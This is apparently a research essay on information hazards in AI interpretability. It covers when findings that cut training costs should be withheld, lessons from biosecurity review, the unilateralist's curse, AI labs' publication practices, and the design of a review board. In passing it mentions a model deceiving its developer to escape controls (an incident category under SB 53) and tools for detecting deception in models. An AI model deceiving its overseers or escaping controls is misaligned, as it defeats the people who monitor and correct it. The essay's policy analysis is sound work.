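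If a second group makes the same discovery, journal editors may have no chance to stop it from publishing. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) points out that preprints remove a late opportunity to review risky biology, and that nobody can redact a preprint once it is on a public server. Imperiale and Casadevall add that researchers can get round a journal's rejection by posting a preprint. Interpretability researchers routinely publish preprints and informal posts, so journal review would miss a lot of their work.

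Staff who move between companies can spread a finding without disclosing it. An engineer who knows that an approach worked at one company can suggest trying it at the next. A closed research network would have the same problem whenever a member changed jobs.

AI agents that do research may shorten the time a result stays secret more than any of the factors above. They are probably most useful for problems where they can try many ideas and measure the results, such as finding a cheaper way to train or run a model.

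If agents made each of the 10 groups ten times as fast, the average wait would fall from five months to about two weeks. Agents could also enable more groups to make the discovery. They may help less in the search for a basic insight, such as an explanation of superposition, because progress towards one is harder to measure.

Agents also make hints more dangerous. A competitor who hears that a certain component wastes computation can now have agents test hundreds of changes to it overnight, instead of taking an engineer off other work to investigate. A team that wants to keep a finding secret therefore has to hide the general direction of its work as well as the details. Conjecture already did this under its policy by treating its interest in a published technique as a secret.

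### When a short delay is worth having

Even a two-week delay can be useful if someone can build a defence in that time. In the model, the chance that a defence taking T months is ready before anyone rediscovers the problem is e^(−nhT), where nh is the monthly rate of rediscovery. If AI agents double that rate but halve the time needed to build the defence, the chance stays the same.

But agents cannot speed up every part of a defence equally. Microsoft's team needed two weeks for the first patch and well over a year to agree on what to publish. If people still have to approve a repair, install it and negotiate its disclosure, those steps will take up a growing share of the available time. Developers and researchers can save time by agreeing on a procedure before they find a flaw.

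The value of a delay also depends on who might misuse the finding. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that keeping an easy discovery secret achieves little when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they can make it themselves. Publicizing it can still be harmful when there are many unskilled attackers, because many of them would never have made the discovery.

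Some secrecy may be justified for interpretability findings that help people remove a model's safeguards. A few experts may already know how, but thousands of other users do not, and the developer may be able to fix the weakness before they learn. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so a delay helps only future versions. The case for secrecy is weaker for findings that make training cheaper, because they mostly benefit a few skilled companies that are also the most likely to rediscover them.

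### Is there a defence against faster progress?

Once a patch makes a software flaw harmless, researchers can safely publish the flaw. A cheaper training method has no equivalent of a patch, so when the secrecy ends, companies can use the method just as they could have before.

Delaying the use of a result may not postpone dangerous AI by much. Suppose companies can afford to train a dangerous model once the cost falls to a quarter of today's, and ordinary progress halves the cost every year. They will reach that point in two years, or in one year if they also have a method that halves the cost. They need the method only by the end of that one year, so withholding it for the first five months would not delay the dangerous model.

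With 10 groups at 2% a month, the method has only a 9% chance of staying secret for the whole year, and withholding it delays the dangerous model by about 12 days on average. But if the cost had to fall only by half, the method would make the model affordable immediately, and withholding it would delay the model by about four and a half months. Secrecy about a one-off saving therefore matters most when that saving would be enough to make a dangerous model affordable. It also matters more if other researchers would build on the method, because an early release would lead to earlier discoveries by them too.

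The closest equivalent to a patch would be safety work that is ready before the stronger models arrive. A trusted team could use the withheld method to train a somewhat stronger model in isolation, then check whether existing tools for detecting deception still work on it. This would give safety researchers a head start, but the team would need a lot of computing power and would have to build the kind of model it was worried about.

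Laws could also reduce the harm. A requirement that models pass safety tests before use would still apply however little their training cost, whereas a limit on training computation would become weaker because the method gets more out of the same amount. But legislators are unlikely to pass a testing requirement in five months, especially if they cannot know about the finding that makes it urgent.

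A team that withholds a finding of this kind should therefore decide what safety work it expects someone to finish during the delay, and set a date to reconsider the decision. If nobody is doing that work, safety researchers lose the use of the finding and may gain very little time.

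## Who should decide

Five parties could decide whether an interpretability finding becomes public: the author, the author's laboratory, the outlets that distribute papers, an independent board, or a government. Those who know most about a finding usually also have the most to gain or lose from its release.

| Decider | What it knows | What it gains or loses from release | Power | Life-science record |
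|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The finding in detail, but often not its commercial uses | Credit and career prospects | Can tell anyone at any time, at the risk of being fired | Fouchier announced his H5N1 result before any outside board had seen it |
| Laboratory | The finding and, in an AI company, how to use it | Gains reputation and recruits, may lose a lead over rivals | Can forbid staff to publish | California's health department withheld a toxin's sequence and strain, which delayed a test of the antitoxin |
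| Journals, conferences and preprint servers | Only the manuscript | An important paper brings prestige | Can reject a paper or ask for cuts, but authors can go elsewhere | Journals agreed to redact the H5N1 papers but could not vet recipients |
| Independent board | What authors submit, plus its members' expertise | Little directly, though members may have interests of their own | Whatever contracts or laws give it | The NSABB could only advise, and in March 2012 reversed its advice of December 2011 |
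| Government | Security threats, but little about the research | National advantage, and blame if something goes wrong | Funding, classification and export controls | The US relied mainly on funding, the Dutch on an export licence |

Authors understand their own work better than any reviewer, but they don't bear most of the risk. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* treats the H5N1 dispute as a principal–agent problem, in which one party hires another that knows more about the work and has different aims. The NIH funded the research to prepare for pandemics. Fouchier shared that aim, but he also stood to gain from visibility and a prestigious publication. When the US tightened its rules, he said he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued with European Union funding. A funder therefore has little power over a researcher who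 can find money elsewhere.

Journals have some power in biology because biologists need journal papers to get jobs and grants, but interpretability researchers usually post their work online first. bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, screens submissions for biosecurity risks, and a server for AI papers could screen for capability gains. But authors could post a rejected paper on their own website, and Anthropic's interpretability team already publishes on its own site. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors about safeguards when they release models or data with a high risk of misuse, but that question does not cover ideas that make training cheaper.

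### One optimistic group is enough

Leaving the decision to authors or laboratories creates a further problem when several of them have the same result. Suppose 10 groups decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous finding to be safe. The chance that all 10 judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

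In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates V with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If each group has a probability p of wrongly getting a positive estimate, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group makes it is about 50% with four groups and 82% with 10. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone, and its estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more groups.

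Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. By the late 1970s, probably four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the design together and published it. They argued that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

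The 65% figure assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and often consult the same engineers, so they may all overlook the same danger. If their judgements always agreed, the chance of publication would be 10%, however many groups held the finding. The real figure is probably between 10% and 65%.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This corrects simple mistakes, but the groups may not know who else has the finding, and asking around could reveal it. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's paper.

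Another remedy needs no communication between groups. Each group can assume that its own estimate is the highest, since its decision only matters if everyone else holds back, and demand a larger expected benefit before it publishes. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much larger, assuming that true values are spread around zero as widely as the errors in the estimates. Suppose both typically vary by 5 points on the scale used earlier for S(r) − C(r). A group that knows it alone has the finding should publish if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 2.7 if two groups have the finding and to 5 if four do. Under this rule, some useful results stay unpublished. A group must also guess how many others have the finding, and following the rule protects nobody if the others ignore it.

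The third remedy is to let someone else decide. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the journals' agreement to screen risky papers may have helped, although it had no legal force. National laws help less, because the most permissive country can then decide for all the others.

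A majority vote can make a wrong decision to publish much less likely. If the 10 groups in the example voted, and publication needed at least six votes, the chance would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. This again assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistake, voting would not help.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. An interpretability group that avoids studying training efficiency is unlikely to find a more efficient way to train models. A vote among groups that have found one would therefore give too much weight to people who are comfortable with capability gains.

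Giving every reviewer a veto can keep harmless findings secret. If 10 reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless finding to be dangerous, and any of them can block it, there is a 65% chance that it stays secret. Conjecture's policy had this weakness, since a private project could become public only if every member agreed.

All these remedies ask people to defer to a group, and the group may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. He probably wouldn't have leaked them if he had imagined a vote among the officials with access to them. They reply that we may remember the dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote among a wider group. They also accept that deference does harm where people are already too reluctant to act alone.

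Interpretability researchers often post preliminary results, which makes it likely that one optimistic group will publish a risky finding. But an employee who finds evidence that a company's model is dangerous may already be under pressure to stay silent, and should not have to win a vote among colleagues before reporting it.

### A company can use what it withholds

A university group that withholds a way to make training cheaper usually has no large model to train with it, whereas an AI company has one. If the company uses the finding itself, its strongest model may improve just as quickly as if it had published, and withholding only keeps the finding from its competitors.

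In the earlier example, withholding a method that halves training costs delayed a dangerous model by about 12 days on average, but only because the finder did not use the method either. If the finder uses it, the dangerous model becomes affordable as early as it would if the method were published, so withholding it gains no time.

A company could argue that its lead is good for safety, because a developer that is well ahead has time to slow down and test its models more carefully. This is possible, but only if the company uses its lead for safety. Its competitors may also take more risks to catch up.

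A withheld finding may improve a model that the public never sees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If a company's most worrying models are the ones it keeps internal, a rule about publication does not stop the company from using a withheld finding in them.

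### How leading laboratories decide

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the new rules required several approvals and put a six-month embargo on certain papers. The embargo reportedly applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

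The company also blocked some papers completely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that the process saved wasted effort by telling researchers early what they could publish, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*.

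These accounts all rely on one newspaper report, and they do not mention interpretability. Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind has continued to publish. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses two posts on the team's change of direction that Nanda had released the day before. But published work cannot show what the company held back. Outsiders also cannot distinguish a six-month embargo to protect Gemini from a six-month delay to test whether a finding is dangerous.

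Anthropic decides case by case, weighing the safety benefit of a release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. This is closer to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommend, but outsiders can't check how the company weighs the two. The choice has also become more commercially sensitive. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to explain publicly why Claude has misbehaved. Such an explanation could embarrass the company or reveal how it trains its models.

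The Information (2026) reported in June that leading AI companies were releasing less research, and that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more in response.

Safety information can be difficult to separate from trade secrets, as a dispute over outside evaluators shows. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to rivals. Another source said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also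 be relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Both companies gave Reuters a more favourable account, which Stan (2026) summarises in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from firms still unfamiliar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts are large.

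Under OpenAI's rule, readers learn that something is missing, but not whether the company removed it for safety or for profit. Anthropic's reports on its models, which run to hundreds of pages, have a similar problem. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Separating safety from trade secrecy

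The clearest evidence that a company is withholding a finding for safety would be that it does not use the finding itself. A company could promise that when it withholds a finding because it might speed up capabilities, it will keep that finding out of its own training and products. A company that wants to use the finding can still keep it secret, but should describe it as a trade secret, not a safety precaution.

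The company could make the promise checkable by entering each withheld finding in a dated register that records why it was withheld, who knows about it, and when it will next be reviewed. An outside auditor would compare the register with the code and settings of the company's large training runs, and interview engineers. The auditor could then publish how many findings the company had withheld for safety and whether it had used any of them, without describing the findings.

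This would work well for a finding like the more efficient layer in the earlier table of invented findings, because an auditor could look for that layer in the next model. It would work less well for a general insight, because an engineer who understands why superposition occurs cannot forget it and may design better experiments without leaving any trace in the code. For such insights, the company would have to keep the interpretability team's results from the people who train its models, which would also make those results harder to use for safety.

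Keeping the promise could cost a company a great deal of money if the finding were a method for halving training costs, and it would do little for safety if a competitor rediscovered the method a month later. The promise should therefore end when the auditor confirms that another company is using the finding. It should also allow safety work, such as using the method in isolation to test whether tools for detecting deception still work on a stronger model.

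Companies might make such a promise and then weaken it. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes several companies that signed safety pledges and then appeared to disclose less. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's on Llama 4 were short and lacked detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. A company could likewise keep a finding off the register by deciding that it did not qualify, so the auditor should also see a sample of the findings the company left out.

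If several companies made the promise together, each would lose less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have a channel for confidential exchanges. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, to detect attempts to copy their models. All three benefit from stopping copying, but each would also benefit from secretly breaking a promise not to use a cheaper method. Such an agreement between competitors could also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

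### Current law covers models and incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, describe new models when they release them, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires a company to submit research papers for review or to publish findings it would rather withhold.

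An interpretability finding could still fall under SB 53 indirectly. Critical safety incidents under the law include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If researchers discovered such deception by examining a model's internal activity, the company would have to report the incident but would not have to publish the method that revealed it. A cheaper way to train models would not count as an incident.

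SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they must publish, but it requires them to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. A register of withheld findings could follow the same rule.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported commitments don't cover research papers, but the standards could call for auditors to check whether a company uses findings it says it has withheld for safety.

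### Designing a board for interpretability

Most findings do not need a board. An author who finds another example of a known kind of circuit can safely publish it after asking an experienced colleague. A board would be useful for the few findings that meet a trigger like the one proposed earlier, and for disputes between authors and their employers.

Choosing the board's members is difficult because the people best able to judge whether a finding would make training cheaper mostly work for companies that could use it. A board of nine might include four engineers who have trained large models but no longer work for an AI company or own shares in one, three interpretability researchers from universities or non-profits, a security specialist and a lawyer. Engineers who still work for AI companies could give evidence but not vote. Osterholm's complaint about the NSABB's speakers suggests that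 the board should also publish the names of those who gave evidence, once this would no longer reveal the finding.

The money for review should come from a pooled fund, so that no company pays for a decision about its own work. Stan notes that Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An evaluator hired by the company it evaluates has a reason to keep that company happy. US biology policy dealt with a similar conflict by placing the decision above the agency that wanted to fund the research. Epstein explains that a refusal at the higher level blocked the project, while approval allowed the agency to fund it but did not require it to.

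Board members should write down their own estimates before they discuss a case, because a vote corrects individual mistakes best when members haven't influenced each other. The board would then decide by majority. It should consider four options: full publication, partial release, sharing with a trusted circle, and withholding. Members would then avoid the all-or-nothing choice the NSABB faced in March 2012.

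The board would also have to be quick. If 10 other groups each have a 2% chance per month of making the same discovery, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them does so within a month, and a 45% chance within three months. The 90 days that US biology policy allows would therefore be too long. An interpretability board could aim for two weeks, plus another month if someone needs to test the finding. If it missed the deadline, the author would be free to publish, so that the board could not suppress a paper by failing to decide.

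The board has to keep its individual decisions secret as well as the manuscripts, because even announcing that it had withheld a paper on attention would show competitors where to look. It could publish its total number of cases and decisions once a year, and release its full reasons after a finding became public. Outsiders still could not judge a current decision, so an auditor with access to the files should check that the board follows its own rules.

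Authors need a way to appeal. A separate panel of three could hear new evidence, such as a test showing that the saving disappears in large models, and the board could reconsider every withheld finding after six months. The panel should decide disputed questions even after the author has received permission to publish. In Fouchier's case, the Amsterdam appeal court declined to rule on the disputed question, which left Dutch scientists unsure whether they needed a licence for similar work.

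Authors might also look for a more lenient reviewer. The 2014 US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research covered every federal agency, so researchers could not take a blocked project to another agency. An interpretability board could ask authors to disclose earlier reviews, but it could not stop them from moving to a laboratory that does not participate.

The simplest way to make the board's decisions legally binding is by contract. Companies, universities and funders could agree to follow them, and require the same of the staff and projects they support. American courts enforce such promises. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, and made him give up his earnings from a book he had published without submitting it.

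A government would find it much harder to silence researchers who had not agreed to restrictions on publishing. US courts presume that orders forbidding publication in advance are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. A federal judge did block the *Progressive* article in 1979, under a law on nuclear secrets, but the government dropped the case after about six months because similar information had appeared elsewhere. No comparable law covers ways to make AI models cheaper to train. The constitutional protection of speech also binds public universities, so they would have to be more careful than companies about what they required of their staff.

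Any contract would need an exception that lets staff warn regulators about a dangerous model, or about a company using a finding it claimed to have withheld for safety, even if the board has ruled that the finding must stay secret. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But an engineer who sees a withheld method used in the next training run may be unable to show that it creates a catastrophic risk, so the contract should protect that report too.

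## Whether review finds the dangerous results: the record

A review board can approve dangerous papers even if it is independent and quick and its decisions are legally binding. Biologists have screened manuscripts and grant proposals for potential misuse since 2003. They have flagged very few, and nobody has measured how many dangerous ones they missed.

### Few flags and almost no refusals

Rappert collected most of the early figures. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology gave extra biosecurity review to 3 of 16,000 manuscripts. Nature's publisher saw dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, flagged three grant proposals by the end of 2006 and decided that none was too risky on balance. It flagged two more between 2009 and early 2014, and rejected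 both on scientific merit.

Holtcamp describes two studies in which NIH researchers went through documents specifically to look for risky work. They flagged a much larger share.

| Who screened | What they screened | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology society's journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 (0.02%) | Extra biosecurity review |
| Nature's publisher, 2005–2008 | 74,000 submissions | 28 (0.04%) | None rejected for this reason |
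| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects on high-consequence pathogens and toxins | 10 (1.3%) | Designated as DURC |
| NIH researchers, 2009 documents | 3,444 progress summaries | 2.9% | First screening only |
| NIH researchers, 2004–2008 documents | 734 research registrations | 1.6% | None judged readily usable for harm after closer review |

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest. Some of this gap comes from differences in the material and the definitions, since "dual-use potential" is much broader than DURC. But an editor who checks for misuse along with everything else may also notice less than someone who checks only for misuse.

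According to Holtcamp, David Resnik and colleagues contacted 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use.

Refusals are rarer still. Rappert, writing in 2014, knew of no formal civilian review since 2003 that had concluded the risks outweighed the benefits. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* also reports that journals hardly ever reject a paper on these grounds, though Musunuri and colleagues mention one journal that rejected manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax. Rejections understate how often editors intervene, however. Berns writes that on several occasions editors persuaded authors to remove or change details.

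### Four pandemic-pathogen projects in seven years

Reviewers had more power under the health department's 2017 P3CO framework, because the department could not fund a project they refused. Yet Epstein counts only four projects reviewed in seven years. Reviewers approved two after asking for changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks. The department funded only the parts of the third project that did not involve enhanced pandemic pathogens, and it did not approve the fourth. Review therefore changed or stopped every project that reached it, but that doesn't explain why so few did.

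The newest evaluation is *High Risk Research* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NIH officials told the auditors that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the DURC list. Most of these probably had no prospect of producing a pandemic pathogen, so the NIH's total of four referrals does not prove that it referred too few.

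A survey by David Gillum and colleagues is more worrying. They asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced pandemic pathogens, and 63 of 361 said yes. Some of the 63 may work at the same place, but Epstein thinks they represent many tens of institutions. He suggests that either the respondents took the category to be far broader than it is, or the policy misses the vast majority of such research.

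Other answers in the survey, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to report doing DURC. They may do more of it or have more people to notice it. About 52% of respondents at government institutions reported DURC, compared with 17% at commercial ones. Commercial institutions may do less of it, or they may have less reason to classify their work under rules for federal funding.

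Another possible explanation is that some researchers removed the risky work from their proposals. According to GAO, when a committee at the NIH's infectious disease institute considers a proposal that might need P3CO review, it tells the researchers they can go through the review, remove the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Anyone who removed the risky work would not appear among the four. If many did, the policy prevented more experiments than the count suggests, but GAO gives no figure for this.

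GAO found that agencies' procedures for assessing risk were broadly consistent with US biosafety guidance, but it did not test whether the reviewers' judgements were correct. Outsiders cannot easily check those judgements, because agencies report the outcomes of DURC reviews to the White House but not to the public. GAO recommended that the health department publish outcomes, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. In 2023 GAO had also asked the department to standardise the terms agencies use to decide which projects to refer, but it had not done so by December 2025.

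### Why reviewers flag so little

Dangerous results may simply be rare. But Rappert argues that the way reviewers work would keep the counts low even if they were not.

Reviewers usually judge one paper or proposal at a time, so they have to show that it adds a danger that earlier work did not. Because science advances in small steps, someone can nearly always reply that previous papers pointed the same way. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers published a genetic change that made mousepox virus kill even vaccinated mice, and critics feared that it might work in smallpox. The researchers later argued that earlier papers, and their own later ones, also showed how to make viruses deadlier. Those papers attracted little attention. Rappert would like reviewers to look at whole lines of research, because funders choose between these anyway. Doing so would also help an interpretability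 board judge a series of papers that are harmless individually but could be dangerous together.

Many review systems also depend on scientists to notice the risks of their own work, and studies suggest that few do. Those who do may act without telling anyone. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or what they disclosed because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer. Still, counts of formal reviews include none of this restraint.

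Reviewers who notice a possible danger have to estimate what unknown people might do with it, at an unknown time, against whatever defences exist by then. Imperiale and Casadevall think that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot judge what can be "reasonably anticipated". Reviewers also tend to assume that research is beneficial while asking for evidence that it is risky, so an uncertain risk usually counts for less than an uncertain benefit. This burden of proof, rather than the uncertainty itself, made reviewers lenient. Rappert points out that after 2001 the US government took drastic measures against other terrorist threats that were just as uncertain.

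Before its first case, an interpretability board would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Few basic results will pass if researchers must show that a finding will not speed up capabilities, and few will fail if the board must show that it will. With a numerical threshold, such as the 5% chance in the sample trigger, neither side has to prove its case, although the choice of number still favours one of them.

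Reviewers also have little chance to learn from past decisions, because nobody systematically collects them. Some publishers print reviewers' comments alongside a paper, and *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* recommends that more publishers do so for risky research. This would show how reviewers reasoned about the papers they passed, but not about the ones they stopped.

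### The same count fits good and bad reviewers

Suppose reviewers screen N papers, of which a share p is dangerous. They catch a share s of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag a share f of the others. The number they flag is

F = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Reviewers at Nature's publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 papers as possibly dangerous. The share of papers that were dangerous, the share of those that the reviewers caught, and the share of harmless papers they flagged are all unknown. If one paper in 10,000 was dangerous, there were about seven, and the reviewers could have caught all of them along with 21 false alarms. If one in 200 was dangerous, there were 370, and the reviewers missed at least 342.

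The lack of a known attack based on a published paper does not prove that reviewers caught the dangerous ones. Suppose reviewers passed ten dangerous papers, and each had a 1% chance per year of leading to an attack. There would still be a 37% chance of no attack in ten years (0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers may also lack the skill to use the research, or may find an easier method. Holtcamp mentions a cult that made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by putting salmonella in salad bars.

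Even after a disaster, experts may disagree about whether research caused it. GAO asked eight experts about accidents and outbreaks caused by gain-of-function research of concern. Seven identified no definite cases, while one thought such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt".

### A screening example

Suppose 1,000 interpretability papers include five that would speed up capabilities enough to justify holding them back. If reviewers catch 60% of these and wrongly flag 5% of the other 995, they would hold three dangerous papers and about 50 harmless ones, and miss two dangerous ones. About one in 18 of the papers they hold would be dangerous.

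| Reviewers | Dangerous papers caught | Dangerous papers missed | Harmless papers held | Share of held papers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 20%, wrongly flag 5% | 1 | 4 | 50 | 2% |
| Catch 60%, wrongly flag 5% | 3 | 2 | 50 | 6% |
| Catch 80%, wrongly flag 1% | 4 | 1 | 10 | 29% |

The reviewers in the middle row delay about 17 harmless papers for each dangerous one they catch, so they would look incompetent to most authors they dealt with. They would still be worth having if holding a dangerous paper prevents more than 17 times the harm that delaying a harmless one causes. That seems likely for a two-week delay and a method that halves training costs, provided nobody else is about to find the method. The case for review would be much weaker if the board held every flagged paper for six months.

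A closer second reading can reduce false alarms. In one of the NIH studies, it cleared everything the first screening had flagged. Suppose the second reading clears 90% of the harmless papers but also clears 20% of the dangerous ones. The board would then hold about five harmless papers and an average of 2.4 dangerous ones.

Reviewers will probably find it easiest to recognise dangers that resemble earlier cases, so the dangerous papers they miss are likely to be the most original. If a few original findings cause most of the harm, reviewers who catch 60% of the dangerous papers may prevent much less than 60% of the harm.

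### What review has cost

Richard Ebright, the critic of the H5N1 research, told Holtcamp that overseeing such a tiny fraction of projects could not bring science to a stop. That is true of full reviews, but someone has to look at every paper to find the few that need one. If a first look takes ten minutes and a full review takes ten hours, the reviewers in the middle row spend about 170 hours on first looks and 530 on full reviews, or about 230 hours for each dangerous paper they catch.

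Delay is the best-documented drawback. Epstein notes that two of the four P3CO projects had been frozen under the 2014 funding pause and did not go to review until 2018. The reviewers approved both with changes, so the researchers waited more than three years for permission to do modified versions of their work. Withholding the botulinum sequence also delayed other laboratories' checks on the toxin.

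Review may also discourage people from entering a field. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid research on dangerous viruses, and they attribute this to the endless debate about it. These surveys measure intentions, not how many people leave. If the debate is the problem, a board that settles cases quickly may do less damage than years of argument without a board.

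### Can experts judge AI research in advance?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether experts agree about AI safety research before anyone has done it. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores.

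Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time across all revised judgements, so discussion did not help by itself. Agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence, but these were fewer than one in five.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did no better than chance. Those at chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which Baig and colleagues note were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small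 differences between models mean little.

TASTE tests whether people can recognise a good proposal, and a good proposal may be safe or dangerous. It also measures agreement rather than success, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Predicting capability gains might be easier, because it is a narrower question that an engineer can answer, or harder, because large gains are rare.

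The researchers in the study also spent only about six minutes on each proposal before the discussions, whereas a board could spend hours on a difficult paper. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The results still suggest that board members should record how confident they are in their estimates, and ask for an experiment when most of them are unsure. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct. Others were about whether a technique would work, which more discussion may not resolve.

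*TastyBench* comes closer to testing whether anyone can foresee a paper's influence. It had AI models predict which papers would gain citations faster, and models near the frontier did badly. *TastyBench* cautions that citations are probably a poor measure of good research. They are also a poor measure of spillover.

### Judging the induction-heads paper without hindsight

Knowing that the induction-heads paper influenced H3 makes the risk easier to see than it would have been for a reviewer in 2022. That reviewer would have read an account of how models complete patterns, with no proposal for a more efficient design. A reviewer who followed the search for alternatives to attention might have guessed that the paper would give engineers something to test, but could have guessed the same about almost any clear explanation of what attention does.

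In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that harmed people's health in Vietnam. Holtcamp thinks reviewers would probably not have flagged the thesis, because Galston did not discuss military uses. A rule strict enough to flag it would also have flagged much ordinary botany research.

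Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. The induction-heads paper seems to have done little to speed up AI progress, but a reviewer in 2022 could not have known that. A fairer test is whether the reviewer's estimate was reasonable at the time. In the earlier example of choosing a release level, the threshold for publishing was a chance of serious harm below 6.25%. With the same values, a reviewer who put the chance at 2% should have approved the paper, even if H3 had gone on to transform the field. A reviewer who put it at 10% should have held the paper back, and its small effect would not prove that estimate wrong.

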